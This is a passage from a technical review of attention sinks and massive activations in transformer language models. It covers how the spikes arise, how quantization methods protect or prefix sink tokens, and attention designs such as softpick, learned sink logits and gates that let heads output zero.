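where $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$, rescaled to length 1, and the weights of the block determine the coefficients $\alpha_j$. In Llama 3.2-1B, column 1417 accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of the squared coefficients, and its few large entries are in the spike channels.

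The quadratic growth therefore still occurs with SiLU included, but the sign of the input then matters. The expression $(s \cdot h)^2$ is the same for $h$ and $-h$, whereas SiLU lets positive values through and blocks negative ones. Accordingly, Mao and colleagues found that the special channel has to be strongly positive in three of the models and strongly negative in the other three. They do not explain why training selects a particular channel.

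### Why the first token sets it off

Almost any token produces the spike if it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each vocabulary item at the start of a text. In Llama 2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items (99.65 percent) became spike tokens. The lowest share across seven models was 98.4 percent. The same items rarely produced spikes at later positions.

The causal mask sets the first token apart, because it can attend only to itself. Softmax over a single score always gives a weight of 1, so every head outputs the token's own value vector, whatever its queries and keys are. For a normalized input $h_1$, the whole attention block reduces to a fixed matrix:

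$$\text{Attention}(h_1) = \sum_{m} O_m V_m\, h_1$$

where $V_m$ and $O_m$ are the value and output matrices of head $m$. At later positions, the output is a mixture that depends on the text. Training can therefore shape the sum of these matrices so that it pushes the first token's vector towards the direction that sets off the spike.

A fixed matrix still gives different outputs for different words, so this argument alone doesn't explain why nearly all the outputs point in the same direction. The exceptions are mostly rare characters whose starting vectors have hardly moved from their random initial values. This suggests that training may have given ordinary vocabulary items a common component that the matrix can amplify.

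Full stops and line breaks can reach the same state from later positions. Their starting vectors are nearly parallel to the learned scale $\gamma$ of the normalization step, which makes them unusually large after normalization. Early heads at these tokens then attend mostly to the token itself, much as they must at the first position. This may explain why sinks differ between BERT and text generators. BERT has no causal mask, so every position can attend to the rest of the text, and a token has to stand out by its identity.

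### From a spike to a fixed key

Before the next attention block reads the spike, RMSNorm (with $\gamma$ at 1) caps it at $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ channels. If one channel has a spike of size $S$ and all the others have size 1, the spike reaches this fraction of the cap:

$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2 + d - 1}}$$

A second quantity shows how far the spike hides the token's identity. Take two tokens with the same spike whose other channels are unrelated. The cosine between their vectors is then about $S^2/(S^2+d-1)$. For 768 channels, this gives:

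| Spike | Share of the largest possible value | Size of the other channels | Cosine between two spike tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 735 | 99.9% | 0.04 | 0.999 |

Growth beyond about 100 adds less than 4 percent of the maximum, and at 100 the two tokens are already nearly indistinguishable. Results from Sun, Canziani and colleagues also suggest diminishing returns. When they trained a 7-billion-weight model without weight decay, its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 34 percent.

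In real models, normalization also removes differences between spikes of unequal size. The two pairs in Llama 2-7B, 2,622 with 1,547 and 802 with 477, both become about 55 and 33. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this more generally, finding that the vectors of different sink tokens in Llama 2-7B varied before the spike but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

The normalized vector of a sink is thus almost empty except for two numbers that hardly change. If $a$ and $b$ are the spike channels, a head in Llama 2-7B computes the sink's key and value roughly as

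$$k_{\text{sink}} \approx 55\,K_a - 33\,K_b, \qquad v_{\text{sink}} \approx 55\,V_a - 33\,V_b$$

where $K_a$ is the part of the head's key matrix that multiplies channel $a$, and likewise for the others. Each head has its own matrices, so it can give the sink whatever key and value suit it by adjusting the few weights attached to these two channels. In particular, it can have a value close to zero for the sink and normal values for all other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore compare massive activations to parameters of the model.

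Whether a head uses the sink then depends on its queries. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to the sink's key than to other keys. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the sink's key in Llama 3-8B is clearly shorter than other keys. It must therefore attract attention by its direction. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while those for the sinks are slightly above zero. A score near zero is enough to draw most of the attention if all the competing scores are well below it.

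The sink's score is also stable. Guo and colleagues ended the same text with 128 different tokens and recorded the attention scores in layer 24 of OLMo-7B. The sinks' scores varied far less than those of other tokens. The sink therefore works like a threshold, because a head attends to another token only if that token's score is close to the sink's or higher.

### Removing the spike from the first token

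Mao and colleagues tested the connection between spike and sink directly by overwriting only channel 894 of the first token in Llama 3.2-1B, just before the block that writes the spike. Across ten sentences, the first token normally received 89 percent of the attention in the next layer. When they set the channel to −7.5 or lower, this share dropped to about 46 percent, and at −25 they confirmed that the massive activations had disappeared.

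Part of the remaining 46 percent is unavoidable, because the earliest tokens have few others to attend to. If all heads spread their attention evenly over a ten-token sentence, the first token would receive 29 percent of it on average. The spike therefore accounts for much of the sink in this layer, but perhaps not all of it.

The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that one channel alone controls the sink. Later tokens have values around zero in channel 894 and produce no spike. Yet the first token kept its 89 percent share when that channel was set to −2.5 or any higher value tested, including zero. Either the other channels of its vector were enough to produce the spike, or the sink did not depend on the spike.

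Guo and colleagues ran a cruder version of this experiment in the small transformers they trained on artificial text. They removed the output of the first layer, which had produced the start token's very long vector. In the next attention block, the scores and the start token's value vector returned to normal. However, removing the layer's whole output took away much more than the spike.

### How little the heads then write

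The argument also requires the sink's value vector to be small, and in several models it is. In Llama 3.1-8B, Guo and colleagues found that the start token's value vectors were much shorter on average than those of other tokens across all layers and heads. In layer 24 of OLMo-7B, the heads together put 90 to 100 percent of their attention on the first token and the full stop for most of training, and the value vectors of both tokens shrank until they were much shorter than those of other tokens.

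This arrangement lets a head be active only on certain inputs. Head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2-7B, described earlier, is active on computer code but not on Wikipedia prose. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start token had the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

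This head is in the first layer, before any feed-forward block has run, so no such block can have produced a spike yet. Gemma's inputs begin with a special start token, and its initial vector is evidently distinctive enough for the head to identify it without a spike.

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention heads that skip an update help the whole network by keeping tokens from blending into one another. How a head skips an update is a separate question.

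### Switching off idle heads

If a head adds nothing, removing it should do no harm. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, using 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. They computed 12 measures of inactivity for every head, including the average attention on the first token, the average length of the value vectors and the average length of the head's output. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they set the output of the heads that were most inactive on that question to zero and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

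They report how many heads they could remove while accuracy stayed within 1 percent of the original. The right-hand column uses whichever of the other 11 measures worked best for each model.

| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
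| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

Picking the best of 11 measures for each model favours the right-hand column somewhat. Still, the length of a head's output relative to the average in its layer was the best measure in 8 of the 14 models. This makes sense, because a head can also produce a small output by attending to several tokens with small values. On Llama-3.1-8B, first-token attention and the measures not based on it selected largely different heads.

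Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that a head can look dormant in its attention pattern while its output still matters. Their results for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct are weak evidence for this, because the model has few strong first-token sinks, at least on the MMLU prompts they used. To select 15 percent of its heads by their attention to the first token, they had to lower the cut-off to 7.7 percent of the attention, and the other 85 percent of heads fell below that.

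Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better case, since removing little more than 1 percent of its heads by this criterion reduced accuracy. But the same criterion allowed 8.56 percent of heads to be removed from the base version, although Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that instruction training hardly changes how heads behave. The exact percentages are evidently sensitive to small differences in accuracy.

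The average of 12 percent and the 80 percent of attention that the first token receives in Llama 3.1 405B measure different things. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed heads for an entire prompt, but a head can abstain for some tokens and not others. The apostrophe head in Gemma would be indispensable in a text with a few apostrophes, even if it abstained at all the other tokens. Zeroing a head also removes any constant vector that it receives from the sink, which the model may rely on. Conversely, a multiple-choice test depends only on the prediction at the end of the prompt, so a head that seems idle in this test may still be needed elsewhere.

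## 2024 to 2026: what quantizing finished models shows

If outliers exist to turn a few tokens into attention sinks, keeping those tokens at higher precision should prevent most of the damage from quantization. Starting in 2024, several groups tested something close to this while looking for better compression methods.

In *PrefixQuant*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) quantized the activations of Llama-2-7B to 4 bits, with a separate scale for each token. In a text of 2,048 tokens, two tokens accounted for 94.7 percent of the squared error at the output of the second layer. Squared error exaggerates the share of tokens with huge values, because a small relative error on a value of 1,500 is a large absolute error. A better test is to treat those tokens differently and see whether the model's predictions recover.

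### Keeping the first token's keys and values intact

In *IntactKV*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran the full-precision model once on the start token, saved the token's keys and values in every layer, and loaded them into the quantized model. They mostly tested this with 3-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The table gives LLaMA-7B's perplexity on web text, which is 7.36 at 16 bits. GPTQ, OmniQuant and AWQ are methods for choosing the quantized weights more carefully than by plain rounding.

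| Method for the weights | Without intact start token | With intact start token | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 9.15 | 8.52 | 35% |
| GPTQ | 8.59 | 8.30 | 24% |
| AWQ | 8.26 | 8.12 | 16% |
| OmniQuant | 8.26 | 8.25 | 1% |

That is well under half of the loss, but the activations were kept at 16 bits, so there was no activation scale for outliers to distort. The rest of the loss came from rounding the weights, which affects every token.

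A second experiment used OmniQuant to quantize LLaMA-2-7B's weights and activations to 4 bits. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell only from 14.74 to 13.70, compared with 5.48 at 16 bits. This model also has a sink at a full stop or line break, which the method left unprotected. For Vicuna, a family of chat models, Liu and colleagues therefore saved the whole system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation), which covers all the sinks. With plain 3-bit rounding, this raised the 7-billion-weight model's score on a conversation test from 4.34 to 4.72 out of 10, compared with 5.31 at full precision.

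### How a prefix keeps later tokens ordinary

Saved keys and values can do more than preserve one token. They can also stop other tokens from developing spikes:

1. The full-precision model processes a few chosen tokens, called a prefix. These tokens develop the usual spikes, and an engineer saves only their keys and values.
2. The quantized model loads the saved keys and values before every text. Each head can then attend to the prefix as its sink.
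3. The text's own first token no longer has to attend only to itself, which is what normally sets off its spike. Later full stops and line breaks stay ordinary too if the prefix already fills their place.
4. The largest activation in the text shrinks, so the quantizer can use a much smaller step.

The quantized model never has to represent the spike, because later tokens use the prefix only through its keys and values, which the model computes after normalization has shrunk the spike.

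*Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces CushionCache, a method based on this idea. It builds the prefix one token at a time, trying every vocabulary item and keeping the one that leaves the smallest quantization error in the text after it. The search stops when a new token no longer halves the error. The method then adjusts the saved keys and values by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed.

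The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text when weights and activations are 8-bit. A fixed scale is one that engineers choose in advance from sample texts and use for a whole tensor.

| Model | 16 bits | Fixed scale | Fixed scale with SmoothQuant | Fixed scale with prefix | Per-token scales, no prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 9,250 | 15,440 | 5.98 | 5.47 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.13 | 9,759 | 14,023 | 7.41 | 6.22 |
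| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 85.51 | 618 | 5.84 | 5.30 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 11.45 | 10.85 | 11.00 | 11.20 |
| BLOOM-7B | 11.37 | 11.93 | 11.55 | 11.50 | 11.47 |

In the first three models, a prefix repairs nearly all the damage, as the sink explanation predicts. Per-token scales also repair it, so the outliers must be confined to a few tokens. SmoothQuant, which rescales whole channels, makes these models worse. OPT's outlier channels are large at nearly every token. In that model, SmoothQuant restores the 16-bit result, while per-token scales recover less than half of the small loss.

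The figures for the LLaMA models are enormous partly because the scale was fixed. When Son and colleagues recomputed the scale for each text, LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 8.01 without a prefix and 5.69 with one.

As expected, the largest value entering the last layer of LLaMA2-7B fell from 2,461 to 25.8, while the median stayed at about 0.23. In LLaMA3-8B and Mistral, attention moved to the prefix and the sinks in the text disappeared. Most of the accuracy gain came from the choice of prefix tokens. On LLaMA3-8B, with the quantization scale recomputed for each text, the token search alone raised average accuracy on seven tests from 58.94 to 67.78 percent. Later tuning added less than a point. The 16-bit model scored 68.83 percent.

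### How many tokens the prefix needs

The search took 12 hours for LLaMA3-8B on four GPUs. Chen, Liu and colleagues found a prefix in 12 seconds by looking directly for tokens with extreme values. They count a token as an outlier if its largest activation is more than 64 times the median of the tokens' largest activations. Their prefix is the most frequent outlier tokens followed by the start token. For Llama-2-7B, the prefix is a full stop, a line break and the start token; for Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B, it is only the start token.

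They then varied the length of the prefix. They quantized the weights, activations, and stored keys and values to 4 bits, with fixed scales for the activations, but kept the prefix in full precision.

| Tokens in the prefix | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333.52 | 90.02 |
| 1 | 74.37 | 6.12 |
| 2 | 6.21 | 5.84 |
| 3 | 6.22 | 6.43 |
| 4 | – | 5.89 |
| 16-bit model, no prefix | 5.47 | 5.32 |

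Llama-2-7B normally has about two outlier tokens per text, and its perplexity drops to near the 16-bit level exactly when the prefix contains two. With that prefix, the outliers stayed at the first two positions. Ten random prefixes of the usual length gave an average perplexity of 66.51, close to the result for a single suitable token, probably because any token becomes a sink in first position but only certain tokens can be the second sink. Mistral fits this explanation less well, because one line break was nearly enough but random prefixes averaged 80.05.

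These experiments help explain why setting LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero destroyed its predictions in earlier work. Later computation needs the sink's keys and values rather than the large numbers themselves, and the massive activations are a way of producing those keys and values. With a prefix, the text's own tokens no longer have massive activations, and the model still predicts well.

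However, prefixing does not show why the model needs the sink. Like the zeroing experiment, it cannot separate the effects of the sink's key and value, because CushionCache and PrefixQuant supply both. A test that kept the key but set the value to zero could separate them.

### Protecting sinks wherever they occur

By 2025, people compressing the key-value cache commonly kept the first few tokens' keys and values in 16 bits as a precaution. Su and Yuan (2025) pointed out in *KVSink* that this misses sinks further into the text. Their method finds the tokens with the largest activations in one known spike channel, at the layer where spikes first appear, and keeps those tokens' keys and values in 16 bits.

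Sinks cause a different problem here because their keys and values are unusually small. Suppose that ordinary keys in some channel lie between 8 and 12 and the sink's key is near 0. A scale covering all of them must span about 12 units instead of 4, so its steps are about three times as coarse. In LLaMA2-7B with fixed 4-bit scales, leaving out the sink tokens reduced the error on keys by 81 percent and on values by 68 percent. When each token had its own freshly computed scale, the sinks did not affect the other tokens.

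On LLaMA2-70B with fixed 4-bit scales, protecting five tokens chosen by their spikes brought perplexity to within 2.5 of the 16-bit model. Protecting the first tokens instead left it at 59.5. Su and Yuan also added their method to KVQuant, a 2-bit method that already spares the first token:

| Model | 16 bits | KVQuant | KVQuant with five sinks protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.12 | 7.46 | 6.52 |
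| LLaMA2-13B | 4.57 | 16.26 | 5.10 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 5.75 | 7.31 | 6.77 |

This recovers 95 percent of the loss for LLaMA2-13B, but only 35 to 40 percent for the other two models. The large gain suggests that LLaMA2-13B has important sinks after the first token, although Sun, Chen and colleagues had found its massive activations only on the first token. PrefixQuant's prefix for the same model, which includes "the" and a full stop, also suggests later sinks.

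Su and Yuan also found that, within a head, the sinks' contribution to the output pointed in nearly the same direction for all tokens, which agrees with the 2024 measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues.

### Rotation spreads an outlier over all channels

Another group of methods needs no theory of what outliers are for. *QuaRot* (2024) multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix $H$, which rotates a vector without changing its length, and applies the reverse rotation to the weights:

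$$y = xW = (xH)(H^{\top} W)$$

The output is unchanged, but the quantizer now works on $xH$. QuaRot uses Hadamard matrices, in which every entry is $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ channels. A spike of size $S$ in one channel therefore contributes only $\pm S/\sqrt{d}$ to each rotated channel. Engineers can merge some rotations into the weights in advance, but others have to run during inference. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) describes one of these, which comes before the down-projection, the last matrix of the feed-forward block.

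Take a token with 4,096 channels whose ordinary values have a typical size of 1 and reach about 4. The square root of 4,096 is 64, so rotation divides a single spike by 64. In 4 bits, the step is the largest value divided by 7:

| Spike | Its share in each rotated channel | Step before rotation | Step after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| 1,500 | 23.4 | 214 | 3.9 |

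Rotation makes the spike of 60 nearly harmless. With the spike of 1,500, the quantization step is still about four times the typical value even after rotation, so rounding erases most of the detail in that token.

Chen, Liu and colleagues found the same limit in Llama-2-7B. At the input of the second layer's down-projection, rotation lowered the peak from over 1,500 to about 15, close to the 14.3 that the formula gives for the 11,008 channels there. A prefix lowered the peak to about 0.07. The error at the layer's output was 54.63 without either method, 7.88 with rotation and 0.04 with a prefix.

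Rotation can even increase the error, as *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) reports for two down-projection layers with massive outliers. The four-channel vector (80, 1, −1, 2) shows how this can happen. A 4-bit quantizer reproduces the 80 exactly and rounds the rest to zero, for a total squared error of 6. A Hadamard rotation turns the vector into (41, 38, 40, 41), which roughly halves the peak. But every channel now holds a large number that can fall between quantization levels, and the squared error rises to about 9.2.

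The few tokens with massive activations also explain why some rotations work better than others. Quantized to 4 bits, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 6.10 with QuaRot's Hadamard matrices and 7.45 with random orthogonal matrices. A Hadamard matrix spreads a single spike evenly, but a random matrix spreads it unevenly because some of its entries are several times larger than average. When *DFRot* (2024) kept the tokens with massive activations in 16 bits, the gap disappeared.

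*SpinQuant* (2024) learns its rotations instead of fixing them in advance. In a 70-billion-weight model with 4-bit weights and activations, plain rounding gave an average accuracy of 35.1 percent on eight tests. Learned rotations merged into the weights raised it to 61.0 percent, and adding Hadamard rotations during inference raised it to 71.0 percent. Much of the difficulty therefore arises where rotations cannot be merged in advance, such as at the input of the down-projection. The query, key and value matrices are less affected because, as *SmoothRot* (2025) notes, they come after a normalization step, which the down-projection does not.

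### At 4 bits, sinks are only part of the problem

Chen, Liu and colleagues combined rotation with a prefix and added the parts one at a time. For Llama-3-8B with 4-bit weights, activations and stored keys and values, and per-token scales for the activations, perplexity developed as follows:

| Added step | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 1,282 |
| Rotation | 24.98 |
| Better choice of scales | 11.70 |
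| Prefix | 7.53 |
| Fine-tuning of each layer | 7.23 |
| 16-bit model, for comparison | 6.14 |

The order of the steps affects how much each one seems to contribute, but a prefix without rotation is not enough. Son and colleagues used SmoothQuant instead of rotation on the same model, with 4-bit weights and activations, and their prefix lowered perplexity from 130 to 29, which is still high. When they added the prefix to QuaRot, which uses rotation, perplexity fell from 8.21 to 7.41. Liu and colleagues got a similar improvement, from 8.21 to 7.54, by keeping the start token intact.

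Sinks account for nearly all the damage from quantizing LLaMA and Mistral models to 8 bits. At 4 bits, weight rounding and smaller outliers at ordinary tokens also matter. Comparisons between complete methods can hide these other sources of error. Llama-3-8B averaged 68.2 percent accuracy on five tests with SpinQuant, 68.7 percent with PrefixQuant's rotation and prefix, and about 71 percent when fine-tuning was added. Most of PrefixQuant's lead over SpinQuant on this model came from fine-tuning rather than the prefix.

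### Peak size and quantization error in 2026

The 2026 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* still lists protected sink tokens and prefixes among the main practical uses of sinks, but describes a shift towards models without sinks. Chen, Tian and colleagues note in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) that rotation and prefixes absorb the largest activations but don't remove them from the model.

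They tested how much these peaks matter when neither method is present. For eight models, they quantized the layer with the largest peak to 8 bits, using one scale per tensor, and computed the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\text{SQNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{\sum x^2}{\sum (x-\hat{x})^2}$$

Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has a low peak, reached 29.1 decibels, meaning the squared error was about 0.1 percent of the squared signal. Most models with medium or high peaks reached roughly 10 to 14 decibels, an error of 4 to 10 percent. But two other Qwen3.5 models with fairly low peaks did much worse than Qwen3.5-0.8B, so the rest of the distribution matters too.

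Clipping the largest 0.1 percent of values lowered the signal-to-error ratio of most medium- and high-peak models to between 0.2 and 0.4 decibels. At that level, the error has more than 90 percent of the signal's squared magnitude, so the clipped values must have held nearly all of it. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, because it depends mostly on a few values whose exact size may matter little to the next block. The test also quantized the residual stream, not the normalized copy that the next block receives. Chen, Tian and colleagues call the test a sanity check and did not measure the models' performance on tasks.

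### Which heads use the sink after quantization

Engineers sometimes list the sink heads in the original model and reuse that list after quantizing the model. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, tested whether the list remains valid with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. In three small models, they measured each head's average attention to the first token over 500 web texts of 4,096 tokens.

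| Model | Rank correlation over all heads | Share of the top 10% of heads retained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.980 | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.990 | 88.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 88.5% |

The overall order hardly changes, but some heads near the cut-off trade places. The high correlations also hide changes within individual layers, because layers differ so much in their average attention to the first token. In layer 22 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, near the end of the network, the correlation between the heads' ranks before and after quantization was only 0.033. No layer in Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar breakdown in rank order. The comparison changed the 16-bit number format as well as the weights, so weight rounding may not account for all the differences.

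Changing the text could affect which heads ranked highest more than quantizing the model did. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Chen, Kuo and Ou compared the top heads on web pages with those on documents from a question-answering test. The overlap (the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in at least one) was 0.36 whether or not they quantized the model for the second set. On the question-answering documents alone, the overlap between the original and quantized models was about 0.89. One would expect such strong dependence on the text if the heads abstain on some inputs and work on others.

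## 2023 to 2026: attention that can output zero, in experiments and released models

Prefixes and rotations work around outliers in a model that is already trained. The alternative is to train a model whose attention heads can output zero without a sink. Bondarenko and colleagues did this in 2023 with clipped softmax and gates, in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Other researchers have since proposed several more designs, two of which are now in widely used models: OpenAI's gpt-oss has a learned sink logit, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has gates.

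### An extra entry in the softmax

A month after the 2023 paper, Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, a blog post, argued that the attention formula contains a small bug and that adding 1 to the denominator of softmax would fix it:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

The ratio between two tokens' weights is unchanged, but the weights now sum to less than one. If every score is strongly negative, all the weights approach zero and the head adds nothing. Miller preferred this to the existing designs because clipped softmax passes back no gradient where it clips and gates add "millions of new parameters". The number of new parameters depends on the gate, though, and the simple version from 2023 adds fewer than 10,000 to BERT-base.

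Since $e^0 = 1$, the formula behaves as if every text contained one more token, with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If the 128 real tokens each have a score of −9.4, together they receive 1 percent of the attention, so the head needs the same logit gap as with an ordinary sink.

Ordinary softmax ignores any change that raises or lowers all scores equally, so a head can avoid an update only by scoring one token well above the rest. With 1 added to the denominator, the head can instead lower all the scores together, and it no longer has to recognise any particular token. If outliers exist to make one token recognisable, this change should remove them. Miller was "99.44% sure" that it would, but ran no experiments.

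Two later designs also add an entry to the softmax. If this entry has the score $z_i$ at token $i$ and the value $v'$, the head's output is

$$c_i = \frac{e^{z_i}\,v' + \sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{e^{z_i} + \sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

| Design | Score of the extra entry, $z_i$ | Value of the extra entry, $v'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's softmax | 0 | 0 |
| Learned sink logit (gpt-oss, 2025) | a learned number $b$ for each head | 0 |
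| Learned key and value biases (2024) | $q_i \cdot k' / \sqrt{d_k}$, with a learned key $k'$ | a learned vector |

Sun, Chen and colleagues built the biases in the last row into small GPT-2 models, which then developed no massive activations. These biases imitate a real sink most closely, because the score depends on the current token's query and the head can add a constant vector whenever it attends to the extra entry. But this result may not carry over to other models. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) cites work by Owen and colleagues from the same year that found such biases unreliable as a remedy for massive activations.

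A learned sink logit is less flexible than an ordinary sink, because $b$ is the same for every token and every text, while an ordinary sink's score can vary with the query. If the real scores are around 0, a head with $b = 9.4$ gives 1 percent of its attention to the real tokens when there are 128 of them, but 25 percent when there are 4,096. Training can produce a larger $b$ to suit long texts, but then a relevant token needs an equally high score before the head responds to it.

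### Softpick

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji's own design, softpick, subtracts 1 from each exponential and sets negative results to zero, but only in the numerator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\max(e^{s_{ij}}-1,\,0)}{\sum_m \left|e^{s_{im}}-1\right|}$$

A token with a negative score gets a weight of exactly zero, so a head whose scores are all negative outputs zero. The scores can be negative by any amount, so the head needs no gap between them to output zero. With scores of 2, 0, −1 and −3, the first token gets a weight of 0.80 and the others get zero.

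The absolute value in the denominator lets tokens with no weight reduce the weight of the others, which seems odd. Zuhri and colleagues first tried leaving negative scores out of the denominator as well as the numerator. Those scores then received no gradient, and they suspect that some heads got stuck outputting only zeros. Sinks also remained, even though the heads could output exact zeros. Bondarenko and colleagues had a similar result with gates that started almost fully open, which failed to prevent outliers. In both cases the model could turn heads off but did not learn to do so enough.

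In the softpick experiments, a model with 340 million weights was trained on 52 billion tokens and one with 1.8 billion weights on 104 billion tokens, each once with softmax and once with softpick. A head counts as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30 percent of its attention on average.

| | 340M, softmax | 340M, softpick | 1.8B, softmax | 1.8B, softpick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
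| Heads with a sink | 63.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Kurtosis | 33,511 | 341 | 74,457 | 2,193 |
| Perplexity per word, Wikipedia | 23.85 | 24.32 | 15.10 | 17.87 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Easy (science questions) | 60.4% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 68.6% |

Softpick removed the sinks at both sizes and cut kurtosis by a factor of 98 in the smaller model and 34 in the larger one. Compared with softmax, the smaller model performed about as well, but the larger one performed clearly worse.

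After quantization to between 2 and 8 bits, the small softpick model consistently did better than the small softmax model. At 1.8 billion weights, the softpick model was worse than the softmax model before quantization, and the gap narrowed as precision fell. These tests provide little evidence about activation outliers because two of the three quantization methods, HQQ and GPTQ, round only the weights.

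Zuhri and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor result at 1.8 billion weights. One is that softpick gives relevant tokens too little weight in long texts. If one relevant token has a score of 5 and 4,000 irrelevant tokens have a score of −5, softmax gives the relevant token 85 percent of the attention. Softpick gives it less than 4 percent, because each irrelevant token adds almost 1 to the denominator. Softpick makes it easy for a head to abstain, but the relevant token in this example would need a score of about 10 to get 85 percent.

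The other explanation is that too many heads output almost nothing. A head counted as dead if its output was practically zero for at least 95 percent of tokens. The share of dead heads peaked early in training, then fell to 9 percent in the small model and 21 percent in the large one by the end. Removing the dead heads raised the large model's perplexity only from 20.9 to 21.5, so they were largely wasted there. In the small model, perplexity rose from 26.5 to 65.4, which shows that heads with almost no output for most tokens can still be essential for the rest.

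### Comparing the designs in small models

The same researchers also trained a 340-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps with each of several designs. These runs were too short for useful benchmark scores, but sinks had already formed in the softmax model.

| Attention | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 271 | 6,453 |
| Softmax with 1 added | 16.4% | 84 | 574 |
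| Learned sink logit, as in gpt-oss | 8.8% | 107 | 1,800 |
| Softmax with a gate | 2.0% | 49 | 136 |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 59 | 282 |
| Softpick without negative scores in the denominator | 25.6% | 312 | 11,055 |

Miller's prediction was partly right. Adding 1 to the denominator reduced kurtosis by a factor of 11, but about half of the sinks remained. The learned sink logit left fewer sinks than Miller's version but had three times the kurtosis, so fewer sinks did not always mean lower kurtosis. The gate produced the lowest kurtosis, although softpick removed more sinks. With only one short run per design, small differences in this table mean little, and the order could change later in training. Ordinary softmax's kurtosis rose from 6,453 here to 33,511 in the full run.

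### Gates in larger models

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested gates at a much larger scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. Most of their comparisons use a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights. This kind of model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks, so each token uses only about 2.5 billion of the weights. The researchers trained each version on 400 billion tokens.

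Their best gate multiplies every coordinate of a head's output by its own factor:

$$c_i = \sigma(W x_i) \odot \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the current token's full normalized vector, whereas the simplest gate from 2023 used only 64 of its channels. A smaller version has one factor per head. The researchers also built gates that lack some feature of the best one, so we can see which features matter. The peak in the table is the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

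| Gate | Attention to the first token | Peak | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One factor per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One factor per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same factors for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same factors for every token and text | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Factors restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

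The last row is the most direct test of the no-op explanation. The gate there can vary from token to token, but it cannot reduce a head's output by more than half. Sinks and large activations stayed close to their levels in the ungated model. To remove them, a gate therefore has to be able to bring a head's output close to zero, which is what one would expect if sinks exist to let heads contribute almost nothing.

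Perplexity depends less on whether the gate can close, since the restricted gate still achieved almost half of the best gate's improvement. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute this part to non-linearity. A head normally applies its value matrix and then its output matrix, which together are equivalent to one linear step, and a gate between them lets the head compute more. They explain the improvement from the gate with constant factors the same way, but that cannot be right, because multiplying those factors into the output matrix would give exactly the same model. Such a gate must help by changing how training proceeds.

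The extra parameters don't explain the gains either. The best gate adds 201 million parameters, but using the same number for additional heads only lowered perplexity to 5.953. A gate with one factor per head adds 1.6 million parameters and lowered it much more. The researchers report that gating causes a slowdown of less than 2 percent.

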